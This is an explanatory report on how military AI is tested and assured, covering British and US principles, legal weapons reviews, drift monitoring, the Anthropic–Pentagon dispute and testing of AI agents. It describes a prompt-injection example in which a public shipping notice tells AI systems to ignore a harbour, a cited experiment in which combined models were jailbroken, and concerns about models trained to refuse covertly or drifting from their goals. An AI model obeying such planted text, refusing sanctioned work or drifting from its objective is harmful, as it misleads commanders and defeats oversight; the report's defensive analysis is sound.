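Human-centricity requires testing to cover the consequences of errors as well as the errors themselves. British teams must identify everyone a system may affect, including the targets of military action, and assess the good and bad effects on each group in every mode of operation. Suppose the recogniser wrongly flags 300 civilian vehicles a year in each of two districts. A patrol checks each vehicle in ten minutes on the plains, but drivers in the hills wait six hours for the patrol to arrive. Drivers would lose 50 hours a year on the plains and 1,800 in the hills. Testing the model alone would not reveal this difference, so the team would need an exercise or a survey of drivers.

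British teams must also consider and reduce harm from intentional bias, whereas the American principle covers only unintended bias. The British principle of responsibility, unlike the Pentagon's, includes accountability for outcomes.

The ministry accepts that nobody may be able to explain a learned model's individual decisions in terms people understand. It argues that "what matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems", which makes testing critically important. NATO likewise counts verification and validation among the ways to make AI understandable.

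This position is sensible because heat maps and a language model's own explanations can mislead badly. But test statistics describe performance across many cases. If 2% of a recogniser's flags are wrong, a commander considering one attack still does not know whether this flag is one of them. Performance data can justify using the system in general, but the commander needs separate evidence about the target.

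### Britain's assurance duties

Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. According to the UK Defence Journal, all the major ones had done so by the time of the ministry's 2025 report. Each organisation's executive board must also send an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the ministry's second permanent secretary, a top civil servant.

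Project teams rate each use of AI by the likelihood and impact of its ethical risks. The rating reflects the risk that remains if the precautions work as intended. The most serious cases go to the second permanent secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. A team that wrongly assumes analysts will catch most of the items its system flags by mistake could therefore give the system a low rating and avoid senior scrutiny. The team needs evidence about the precautions before it settles the rating.

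The directive calls for three separate datasets, one of them for an independent team that verifies the model. Testing has to cover the whole intended operating context, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. When AI replaces a person or an older system, a team may argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. This gives testers a benchmark, but equal error rates can still mean different risks. Ten copies of one model may all send their convoys over the same weak bridge, whereas ten human planners will probably make different mistakes.

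The ministry forbids the use of AI if gaining confidence in a system is too difficult by any method. It has no general list of banned systems because it judges compliance by how a system does something rather than what it does.

The ministry describes the directive as an ideal end state because many supporting tools are still being developed. The toolkit for assessing ethical risk is not public, according to the AI Knowledge Tree, a British research project. Outsiders who read the directive's duties therefore cannot see exactly how teams score a risk.

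### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The requirement applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts it. Britain has ratified the protocol. The United States and India have not, but the Pentagon reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

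The article does not specify who should conduct the review or what tests it needs, and it does not require states to publish the results. Reviewers usually consider the weapon's normal or expected use, since almost any weapon could be used unlawfully. They may approve the weapon, reject it or approve it with restrictions.

An armed drone clearly needs a legal review. The recognition software on an unarmed drone is a harder case, because it injures nobody itself but what it flags may determine whom the artillery attacks. States differ on whether such software is a "means or method of warfare". A cautious army would review it anyway, since its errors can lead to the same deaths as an armed drone's.

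### Evidence on distinction and proportionality

The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. It also prohibits weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective.

Suppose the army arms its drone and lets it attack whatever the recogniser flags. The recogniser flags 95% of armoured vehicles (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. At the front, 900 of every 1,000 vehicles are armoured, so the drone would attack 855 armoured vehicles and one civilian vehicle. On a road behind the front, only 50 of every 1,000 are armoured, so it would attack about 48 armoured vehicles and ten civilian ones. About one attack in six on that road would be on a civilian vehicle.

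The law sets no maximum error rate. A reviewer might approve the drone for use at the front but require human approval for each attack on the road. To decide this, they need:

- error rates for each kind of protected person or object, such as ambulances and buses
- results for each kind of terrain, weather and enemy deception in the expected use
- an estimate of how many civilians and military targets the drone will meet
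- trials of whether it stops attacking soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight
- the share of mistaken attacks that an operator can cancel in time.

Proportionality prohibits an attack if its expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. That judgement depends on the particular attack, so nobody can make it in a review years earlier, but a reviewer can check whether commanders will have the information they need to make it.

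Testers can measure how far from its aim point a weapon lands, how widely its effects spread and how well any software estimates the number of civilians nearby. Suppose the software is exactly right about 90 of 100 test buildings but reports two people in each of the other ten, when each holds 12. Its average error is only one person per building, but in those ten cases a commander would weigh two deaths instead of 12 against the military advantage. The reviewer needs to see the largest underestimates and the conditions that caused them.

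No test can establish how many deaths would be excessive. If software gave each attack a proportionality score, the score would reflect a judgement its designers had already made, perhaps without knowing anything about the battle.

### When a changed model needs a new review

Article 36 does not specify how much a weapon has to change before it counts as new. A small update to a learned model can matter a great deal. Suppose a new version of the recogniser finds more tanks and makes fewer errors overall, but wrongly flags 3% of ambulances instead of 0.1%. It would meet a contract requirement based on average performance, even though the legal approval may have relied on the 0.1% figure.

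One solution is for the reviewer to list the test results on which the approval depends. Testers would repeat those tests after each update and request a new review if any result became materially worse. To show with 95% confidence that the false-flag rate for ambulances is below 3%, they would need 99 independent trials without a false flag. To show that the rate is still no higher than 0.1%, they would need 2,995 such trials.

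The UK Ministry of Defence requires tests of both existing and new behaviour after an update, partly because retraining can erase some of what a model had learned. It also requires new evidence after substantial changes to the host system, such as a different processor. If the context of use changes, officials must re-examine how people control the system. A drone approved for the front might therefore need a new legal review before it patrolled a road, even with the same software.

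A model that keeps learning in service is harder to review because it has no fixed version. The army could freeze it between reviews, or the reviewer could approve limits on how far its behaviour may change. The limits would help only if someone monitored the model and could stop it when it exceeded them.

### Is lawfulness a sufficient standard?

In the January 2026 strategy, Secretary Hegseth told the Department of War to put standard "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He also rejected models with usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

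The argument for this approach starts with who has authority. Congress makes the laws, the president and the secretary command the forces, and commanders answer for their orders. A software company has no such role, just as a missile manufacturer does not choose targets. If a supplier could decide which lawful missions its model would support, commanders might have to plan around its interpretation of a contract, and the model might refuse a request in the middle of a battle.

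Existing rules also limit what a commander may do with a model. The law of armed conflict prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and Directive 3000.09 requires testing of autonomous weapons. On this view, a supplier's limits are unnecessary if they repeat the law and illegitimate if they go beyond it.

The counter-argument is that legal permission to use a tool for a task does not make the tool capable of it. The law allows an army to plan fuel deliveries with a language model, even if the model often gets the distances wrong. Some legal rules depend on reliability, such as the ban on weapons that nobody can direct at a military objective. But most military work, including logistics, medical notes and translation, has no legal minimum for accuracy. "Any lawful use" also covers far more uses than testers can reproduce, whereas the "reliable" principle calls for explicit, well-defined uses.

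A contract that permits every lawful use can coexist with responsible-AI principles if the Pentagon allows only the uses that its test evidence supports. The supplier would have no veto, but its warnings would still matter because it may know about failures that military testers have not seen. This arrangement depends on the Pentagon testing each use and enforcing the resulting limits, so it gives less protection if officials treat the contract's permission as approval to use the system.

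### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to accept the clause without two exceptions prohibiting mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive set out this position on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He agreed that the department makes military decisions and said the company had never objected to particular operations.

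Only the second exception was mainly about reliability. Amodei argued that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and said the department had declined an offer of joint research to improve them. The statement included no error rates or test results, so readers could not check how far the systems fell short or what would fix them. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered data about a person. That objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate model, and might be stronger.

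The Pentagon's written strategy demands that it be allowed any lawful use of AI. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei quoted Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell restating those terms: "we only allow all lawful use." Hegseth said that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

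Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) announced a court challenge and said the label applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts.

On 5 June, President Trump added to the pressure with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, the memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their AI. It also makes the military chain of command accountable for the use of AI.

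The memorandum requires suppliers to get government approval before they disable, degrade or modify a model that troops depend on (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). This could keep a model as it was when testers evaluated it, but could also delay an urgent repair.

Two courts then reached different conclusions under different legal rules. In August a federal judge in California found that the designation challenged there was unlawful retaliation and that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it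 performing authorised functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the statute concerned sabotage and similar interference, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

Testing could address part of Katsas's concern. If the department held a fixed copy of a model on its own network, it could confirm that the parameters had not changed and measure how often the model refused lawful requests. But if the supplier had trained the model to refuse only in rare circumstances, those refusals would be as hard to find as the effects of poisoned data. Neither ruling settled whether Claude is reliable enough for any particular weapon.

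Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case on 13 October. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree. In September, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said the department had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

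### International commitments on testing

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, contains the most specific international commitments on testing. States that endorse it agree to test and assure the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI within its well-defined uses and throughout its life. For systems that keep learning, they should check that critical safety features have not deteriorated. They should also take steps such as legal reviews to ensure lawful use. By late 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed it, including Britain and most other NATO members, but not China, Russia or India. The declaration is not legally binding and does not specify how much testing is enough.

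A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 states, including the United States and China, supported its Call to Action, which advocated research, testing and assurance before armed forces adopt AI. The second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action that also gained about 60 supporters, but China was not among them. The passage on testing that Helmer and colleagues quote commits states only to further discussions about measures such as rigorous test protocols, accreditation and continuous monitoring, not to adopting them.

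Support had fallen by the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration, which called for robust testing and risk assessments. Britain, France and Germany signed, but the United States and China, the two leading military AI powers, did not. The Pentagon's own testing rules remained in force despite the US decision.

At the Seoul session that Helmer and colleagues describe, Adam Hepworth of the Australian Army suggested that states share data on how their AI performs, to build confidence in one another. Allies could do this most easily, because they already exchange secrets. Rivals have less reason to, since an enemy that learned which camouflage defeats a recogniser could use it to hide its tanks.

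## Assurance from design to use

Allies that exchange test results need to know which version of a system was tested and whether it has changed since. An army needs to know the same about its own equipment, since it may fly a drone for ten years and retrain the recognition model every few months. Testing has to continue after fielding and keep pace with changes to the model. The Department of Defense therefore spreads operational and live-fire testing across a system's design, development, deployment and use.

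### The recogniser at each stage

| Stage | Question | Evidence | Who produces it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | What must the recogniser do, and can anyone test it? | Intended use, claims and measures; a survey of available images; trials of mock-up screens | Programme office, with testers and analysts | Whether to start building, and what to put in the contract |
| Development | Does the model work, alone and inside the drone? | Scores on withheld images, simulations, bench tests and early flights | Developer and government developmental testers | Whether to begin the operational test |
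| Deployment | Can an ordinary unit do its reconnaissance with it? | Missions flown with typical analysts against a realistic enemy | Operational test agency | Whether to field it |
| Use | Does the earlier evidence still apply? | Monitoring data, analysts' reports and repeated tests | Units, programme office and test agencies | Whether to keep, restrict, retrain or withdraw it |

Design choices limit what testers can measure later. If a drone has no memory to spare for samples of its camera input, testers cannot check whether that input has changed. The Department of Defense notes in its developmental guidebook that such a check may need instruments that no single mission requires, so testers have to argue for them early. *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025) describes a measure that programmes assess for the last time before the test strategy. It covers whether end users helped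 to develop the requirements, and whether those requirements specify activity logs and the system's behaviour outside the model's safe limits.

The programme manager also draws up a table, the integrated decision support key, that lists the major decisions and the test data each one needs. Engineers usually train several models before they find a satisfactory one, so a schedule that allows for each test only once will be too short. The guidebook suggests marking every test as single, repeated or nearly continuous.

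During development, testers examine the images before they rely on a score. If the test images closely resemble the training images, a good score is little evidence of how the model will perform in new conditions. If the two sets have almost nothing in common, the model may fail without the testers learning anything useful. Testers generally lack good measures of how well a dataset matches the operating environment, so experts have to judge the match until flight results arrive.

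Engineers then move the model from a digital simulation of the drone to a bench with real hardware, a prototype, and finally a near-production aircraft. Each step is more realistic but slower to repeat. If a fault first appears in flight, the engineers may have to return to the training images while managers want to continue work on the rest of the drone.

Before the operational test, reviewers ask whether any unexpected behaviour appeared during development, what caused it and how quickly people could stop it. Service members can take part in the test only after a safety evaluator has released the system for that purpose. If the recogniser passes, the army can give it to one unit first to limit the damage from anything the test missed.

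### Four kinds of testing

CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) divides the work into four kinds of testing, which overlap:

- Model testing evaluates the model and its data against measures that reflect the mission. It belongs mainly to development, and testers repeat it after retraining.
- Systems integration testing checks whether the model works reliably and securely with the drone's other parts. It begins once the model has passed its own tests, and starts again when a part changes.
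- Human-systems integration testing evaluates whether the system helps people to understand their situation, decide and act. It can start during design, with analysts trying out mock-up screens, and continues in use.
- Operational testing, as CDAO uses the term, covers any trial under realistic mission conditions, including trials during development as well as the formal test before fielding.

Suppose model testing shows that the recogniser flags 95% of the armoured vehicles in view. Integration testing shows that only 96% of these flags reach the analyst in time, because the drone's data link sometimes lags. Human-systems testing shows that analysts accept 90% of the correct flags they see. The unit will then report about 82% of the vehicles in view (0.95 × 0.96 × 0.90). If an operational test shows that the planned flight routes cover only 70% of the vehicles in the area, the unit will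 report about 57% of all the vehicles there.

This multiplication is valid only if each test used vehicles like those that got through the previous step. Analysts who practised on clear pictures of tanks might accept far fewer of the recogniser's correct flags when the tanks are under nets.

### Why results do not carry over

To fit the recogniser onto the drone's computer, engineers might store each parameter in one byte instead of four, which would shrink a model with 200 million parameters from 800 megabytes to 200. Suppose this lowers overall recall only from 95% to 94%, but all the missed detections it adds are of vehicles filmed from 1,500 metres, which make up 5% of the test images. If recall for those vehicles was 90% before the change, it would now be 70%.

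An easy way to find such damage is to run both versions on the same images and examine those where their outputs differ. This is a form of differential testing, which the Department of Defense lists among the methods for operational testers. It cannot reveal mistakes that both versions make.

New hardware can also invalidate a result. A lighter camera mount might vibrate more and blur the picture, and a brittle model may fail because of a dirty lens. New users can change the result too. If analysts in the next unit have had only two days' training and accept 75% of correct flags instead of 90%, the share of vehicles reported falls from 82% to 68%, even though the drone is the same.

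An assurance case helps to identify which evidence remains valid after a change. If a system gets a new processor, for example, auditors need not recheck the record of where the training images came from, but testers have to measure again how quickly flags appear, because the new processor could affect that speed.

### Simulation as evidence

Simulation can cover conditions that are too rare, dangerous or numerous to test in flight. The Pentagon distinguishes three kinds of simulation. In live simulation, real people operate real equipment; in virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment; and in constructive simulation, the people are simulated too. In a virtual battle, analysts could face a surge of alerts and a failing data link without putting an aircraft at risk.

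The Department of Defense quotes advice from the Defense Science Board on combining simulation with live tests. Testers explore thousands of cases in simulation and measure performance statistically. They then test the real system to confirm that it matches the simulation in extreme cases.

For example, a simulator might predict a recall of 92% over fields and 85% over woods. The team flies 60 independent passes over each and finds 54 vehicles in the fields (90%) but only 36 in the woods (60%). The simulator is clearly wrong about woods. Its prediction for fields may be right, but the agreement is limited evidence, because 54 successes out of 60 are consistent with a true recall from about 80% to 96%.

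Simulated results can support an operational evaluation only if officials have accredited the simulation for that use. The Pentagon wants the checks to focus on how accurately the simulation represents the system's performance and environment. Testers also have to track the simulation's hardware and software, since updates may change the results.

A simulator's existing accreditation may not be enough for testing AI. A simulator built to train pilots might repeat the same dozen trees throughout a forest. This would hardly matter to pilots, but a target-recognition system might find a tank much more easily against the repeating pattern. Small errors in the timing of sensor inputs can also make a simulated model behave differently from the real one. CDAO expected simulations accredited for conventional systems would probably need fresh checks for AI. According to the 2025 guidebook, it did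 not yet consider current simulations ready to test AI under realistic mission conditions.

High-fidelity simulations are expensive to build and slow to run, so testers can search for failures with a simple simulation, check them in a detailed one and test the most important cases in flight. But according to the guidebook, validation methods cannot cover conditions that lack live data and in which the system's behaviour may change abruptly. Simulation is therefore better at finding failures to investigate than at showing that none exist.

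### Events that make evidence expire

Drift is a change in a system's inputs or behaviour after testing. It weakens the evidence from those tests. Some changes are deliberate and easy to date, while others go unnoticed for months.

| Event | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Engineers add images of vehicles in snow | The model on all its old conditions as well as snow, then the drone and its users |
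| New data feed | The army adds a thermal camera | The model on thermal images, and how the drone combines the two feeds |
| New mission | A unit uses the drone to watch a border at night | Whether the system suits the new use at all |
| Adversary adaptation | Tank crews start using a new kind of net | Recall against the new net, and analysts' ability to spot it |
| Gradual drift | Dust slowly scratches the lenses | Recall with worn cameras |

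Retraining calls for regression testing, which repeats earlier tests to check whether a change has broken something. Suppose the old recogniser found 920 of 1,000 test vehicles and the new one finds 940. The new version might have found 50 vehicles that the old one missed, but lost 30 that the old one found. If those 30 are all rocket launchers, an artillery commander may prefer the old version.

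A model can also perform worse without changing at all. In the next example, the recogniser finds 96% of tracked armoured vehicles and 76% of wheeled ones. At the time of the test, 80% of the enemy's armoured vehicles are tracked. Six months later, the enemy has lost many of them and relies mostly on wheeled vehicles:

| | Tracked | Wheeled | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in the test | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
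| Found in the test | 768 | 152 | 920 |
| Vehicles six months later | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Found six months later | 384 | 456 | 840 |

Overall recall has fallen from 92% to 84%, below the 90% in the sample reliability claim, although recall for each class has not changed. Rerunning the original test would not reveal the drop, because that test uses the old mix of vehicles.

Because the testers measured recall for each class separately, they can calculate in advance when the claim will fail. If *w* is the share of wheeled vehicles, overall recall is 0.96 − 0.20*w*, which drops below 90% once *w* exceeds 30%. The army could use that 30% threshold as a trigger for action.

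An army would need to count carefully, because the recogniser misses more wheeled vehicles than tracked ones. When wheeled vehicles make up 30% of those in view, they account for only about 25% of the correct flags. An army that meant to act at that point would act too late if it waited for wheeled vehicles to make up 30% of the flags.

### Monitoring, triggers and reversion

The Department of Defense requires every test strategy to include a plan for monitoring changes in the design or environment that may call for more testing. The strategy must also list the measures that testers re-evaluate in service, as sensors, data feeds and threats change. The programme manager sets the criteria that trigger new tests and reports after fielding. Test organisations must enable "timely detection of data drift" and support safeguards such as automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version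 or a safer mode.

The department sets no general thresholds or intervals for retesting, so a weak trigger could satisfy the wording. For example, if the rule is "retest after a significant change", people have to argue about what is significant when they are busiest. A better trigger for the drone might be any change to the model or camera, a share of wheeled vehicles above 30%, or a poor result in a monthly check.

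Monitors usually compare recent inputs with the training and test data, which takes little work because nobody has to identify the vehicles in the video. But a change in the inputs, such as slightly greener fields, may be harmless, and a new camouflage net could hide a tank completely while altering only a few pixels. The army therefore also needs to measure results by having people search samples of video for vehicles the recogniser missed.

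Suppose analysts check 100 independent vehicles a month and raise an alarm if the recogniser found 87 or fewer. With a true recall of 92%, they would raise a false alarm about once every 18 months. If recall fell to 84%, the chance of an alarm in the first month would be about 83%. Checking only 20 vehicles a month would make it much harder to tell drift from chance variation.

Monitoring that tracks only version numbers can also miss changes inside the system, such as when an AI agent's stored memory alters its behaviour.

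Reverting to an earlier version helps when an update caused the problem, but not when the problem is a new net that the earlier version cannot see through either. The earlier version may also not work with newer camera software, so testers should rehearse the reversion and check that the two work together. For this drone, a safer mode could show the video without flags, but analysts who have relied on flags for a year may have become worse at searching without them.

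### The Air Force in 2023 and what followed

The Air Force asked outside experts how ready it was for this kind of testing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that the service had tested its AI mostly through ad hoc processes. The Pentagon's operational test office had not yet published formal guidance for AI, and the Air Force had no standard way to measure how well people and AI worked together. The committee concluded that the Air Force could not successfully incorporate AI without significantly better testing.

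The National Academies committee found that the projects it reviewed had mostly followed sound commercial practice. Their improvised tests were therefore not necessarily bad, but the methods were inconsistent and would not scale to many systems. The committee also found no clear line between developmental and operational testing for AI, and called for designers, testers and users to work together continuously. Most models at the time did not learn in the field, it said, but engineers might retrain them there, which would require regression testing.

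Nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the service chiefs had the power to make the necessary changes across the department. The committee recommended appointing a senior "champion" for AI testing, with money and authority. The Air Force had put General Ellen Pawlikowski in charge of experimentation after an earlier National Academies study gave similar advice.

The Pentagon has since filled some of these gaps. CDAO (2024) released frameworks for the four kinds of testing in May 2024, and the operational test manual and developmental guidebook followed within a year. CDAO also runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, whose web page lists products for testing models and making results reproducible and traceable. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2025) describes a test hub that a research team built to assess AI quickly and consistently. The Department of Defense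 wants programmes to use simulations and shared data continually instead of treating tests as separate events, an approach called "T&E as a Continuum".

These documents and tools address the complaint that there was no guidance, but they do not show that the Air Force now tests its AI well. As of February 2025, the Department of Defense had still not published procedures or standards for verifying, validating and accrediting machine-learning models. Continuous testing also requires programmes to keep test teams and equipment that they might have let go after fielding a conventional system.

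### Does continuous testing ever end?

At the end of a conventional test, a system either meets its requirements or does not. If testing never ends, programme managers can always promise to fix a failure in the next version. They may then field an unfinished recogniser and leave its analysts to discover the faults in combat. In slides for a 2023 conference, Alexander listed the related risk that the services would field AI-enabled systems before testers could define and carry out adequate tests.

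Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. Suppose ten successive versions all fall just short of the required recall, and each has a 5% chance of passing a fresh test. The chance that at least one passes is 40%.

Continuous testing should supplement the tests done before fielding, not replace them. The framework by Kapusta and colleagues, for example, includes both explicit approval gates and monitoring after fielding. Ending testing at a fixed point would not make the recogniser any more finished, because the enemy could change its vehicles the following month.

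This reply works only if the gate applies to a fixed version with thresholds set in advance, and if the testers allow for earlier failed attempts. It also assumes that someone will withdraw a system when its evidence expires. That is harder than refusing to field it, since troops may have come to depend on it. The army could make withdrawal easier by giving each approval an end date. If the date passed without new evidence, the drone would return to plain video, and anyone who wanted the flags restored would have to show that the recogniser still worked.

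## AI agents and the assumptions behind testing

An end date on an approval works best if the system stays the same until then, or if someone records every change. AI agents often meet neither condition. An AI agent pursues an assigned goal over many steps and chooses its own actions and tools. It usually combines a large language model with software that keeps a memory, connects the model to databases and other programs, and feeds the result of each step into the next. The drone's recogniser performs one narrow task on each object in view, whereas an agent assigned to keep a commander's map up to date might query a radar, read last week's reports, hand part of the work to another agent and then redraw the map.

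### Rules that stop short of agents

The Department of Defense's operational test manual of December 2024 excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to make a series of choices. The department promises to update the manual when test procedures for them mature. Most agents run on language models, which are generative, and developers often train those models with reinforcement learning too. Agents are harder to score than image recognisers because an agent may make many choices on the way to a plan, and some of them may not have a right answer, as every test image does.

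The update had not appeared by the summer of 2026. *DoW Issuances*, an official Department of War list of manuals with entries up to 10 July, still gave the original date and showed no changes. The developmental guidebook of February 2025 leaves generative AI to a later edition. In its September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense acknowledges that its measures for teams of people and autonomous systems are not yet comprehensive or mature. Agents must still be tested under the general rules on operational testing and a separate manual on software, but testers have no official procedure written for agents.

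According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded OpenAI a contract in June 2025 to develop agents for warfighting, intelligence and decision-making. In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War set up Agent Network, a project to develop agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

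The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announced the project's launch in June 2026. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. CDAO leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. The project builds on software from Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra. The Pentagon renamed CDAO in November but said that existing programmes would continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

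The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" but did not describe the tests. It also said that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) noted that concerns persist about the power and governance of software agents. A commander who makes every decision still chooses from the options the agents present, so testers have to look for missing options as well as bad ones.

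### What test methods take for granted

In August 2026, Richard and colleagues asked how much confidence existing test methods can justify in AI agents used for command and control, the work of directing forces and adjusting their orders as a situation changes. They screened 26 documents, mostly from US, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 test practices. For each practice, they worked out what testers must assume about the system for the results to mean anything. They also interviewed a dozen specialists in testing, procurement, AI evaluation and military AI policy.

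The study covers only public documents, so classified programmes or informal practice may already deal with some of the problems. The researchers found their interviewees through personal contacts. They ran no experiments and inferred the difficulties from descriptions of agents and test methods. Their findings are therefore more useful as a list of things to check than as evidence that anyone has tested a particular system badly.

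They identified eight assumptions in four groups:

| Group | What testers assume | What agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | Put together new actions during a task |
| Specifiability | Testers know the inputs in advance | Choose which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and platforms stays fixed | Gain new tools and partner agents after fielding |
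| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Build each step on the last, so small variations accumulate |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Store memories that alter later behaviour |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | Reorder their priorities as circumstances change |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Delegate work to each other, often in ordinary language |
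| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to intervene | Act faster, and in more places, than one person can follow |

The first group concerns whether testers can describe a system well enough to design tests for it. In one of the study's scenarios, an agent proposes new tasks for military units. It might suggest moving a maintenance unit between two support areas, or reassigning the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both are "unit reassignments", so a tester who samples one case from that class could pick the harmless one and miss the dangerous one.

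Unknown inputs are also a security problem, because a language model may treat retrieved text as an instruction. An enemy could write in a public shipping notice that any AI system should disregard a certain harbour, and the notice would pass format and length checks. Testers can limit which sources an agent may consult, but they cannot read in advance everything those sources will contain.

The set of connected systems can change for political as well as technical reasons. In the study's coalition scenario, an allied country connects its own agent to a shared network and brings its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authority. The list of systems that testers certified is then out of date, and it may no longer be clear which country is answerable for a recommendation.

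A changing objective is harder to detect. If an agent moves fuel from one brigade to another, it may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent. The order looks the same in both cases, so testers can tell the difference only if they know what information the agent had and what the commander wanted. Richard and colleagues found no established standard for distinguishing sensible adaptation from a drifting goal.

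Whether people can supervise an AI agent depends on their understanding, attention and time, which testers have to measure using human participants. The study identifies the problem but does not assess solutions.

### A naval agent with a memory

In another scenario, an agent maintains a shared map for a group of warships. It combines data from surface radar, aircraft, underwater sensors and allied reports, and decides for itself which sources to query when something is unclear. When one officer relieves another, the new officer inherits the map and everything the agent has stored.

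The agent stores its inferences along with its observations and does not distinguish between them. Suppose that on Monday it detects a boat moving slowly near fishing grounds and records it as a trawler. On Thursday the boat turns towards the warships. The agent retrieves the stored label, treats the boat as identified and uses its queries on other contacts. A fresh copy of the software, with the same sensor data, would mark the boat as unidentified and send an aircraft to look.

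Nobody has updated the software, so the version number is the same as on the day of the test, and the usual rule to retest after a declared change does not apply. If testers measured 95% correct identifications with an empty memory, that figure stopped describing the agent soon after the ships left port, as its memory filled. Erasing the memory at every change of watch would restore the tested state but also remove the continuity that made the agent useful.

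The officer on watch cannot judge how far to rely on a label, because one based on a sighting an hour ago looks the same as one based on a guess three days ago. Engineers could attach a source and a time to each item when the agent stores it, which would also help investigators, but few deployed systems seem to do this.

Testers can run the agent on the same events with several saved memories, for example from one day, one week and one month at sea, and compare the results with those from an empty memory. They can also change one stored item at a time to see which ones affect the results. To test corrections, they could plant a false label and have an officer correct it. They could then measure how long the false label remains in summaries or in other agents' memories, since a correction that takes six hours to reach every copy may be too slow for a battle.

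The agent's choice of sources complicates even a simple comparison. Suppose it identifies 95% of contacts in clear weather and 85% in fog, when it also relies more on underwater sensors. The drop might come from the fog, the change of sources or both. Complete logs of its queries narrow down the possible causes, but testers may need further trials with the sources fixed to separate the two effects.

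### A plan from several agents

In the study's planning scenario, a coordinating agent receives a campaign objective, divides the work among three other agents (for supplies, strikes and intelligence collection), and merges their answers into a plan. The plan can fail even if each answer is good on its own. For example, the strike agent might assume that a battalion crosses a river on day three, while the supply agent schedules the battalion's fuel to arrive on day five.

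If each of the three agents independently gives a sound answer in 95% of cases, all three will be sound in about 86%. If one in ten of those sets of answers contains a conflict like the one over the river, only 77% of plans will be usable. Testing the agents separately could not reveal these conflicts. A human staff might have noticed them while talking to each other, but the coordinating agent has replaced those conversations.

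Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt on a similar effect in security. Two language models gave unsafe answers less than 3% of the time when attacked separately, but an attacker who used them together succeeded 43% of the time. The experiment shows that models with acceptable individual test results can be unsafe in combination. It does not measure how often a military planning system would fail, because the attacker chose the combination deliberately.

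The planning agents can also produce different plans from identical information, so two headquarters might receive conflicting advice although neither made a mistake. Testers have to measure how widely the plans vary, since they cannot compare each plan with a single correct one. This variation makes it hard to tell whether a new arrangement of agents is an improvement. In seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported benefit was smaller than the ordinary difference between runs.

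### Success over long tasks

A small chance of error at each step can become a large chance of error over a whole task. If an agent needs *n* steps to go right, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing the task without an error is *p* to the power *n*. At 99% per step, an agent completes about 60% of 50-step tasks:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
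|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 60% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

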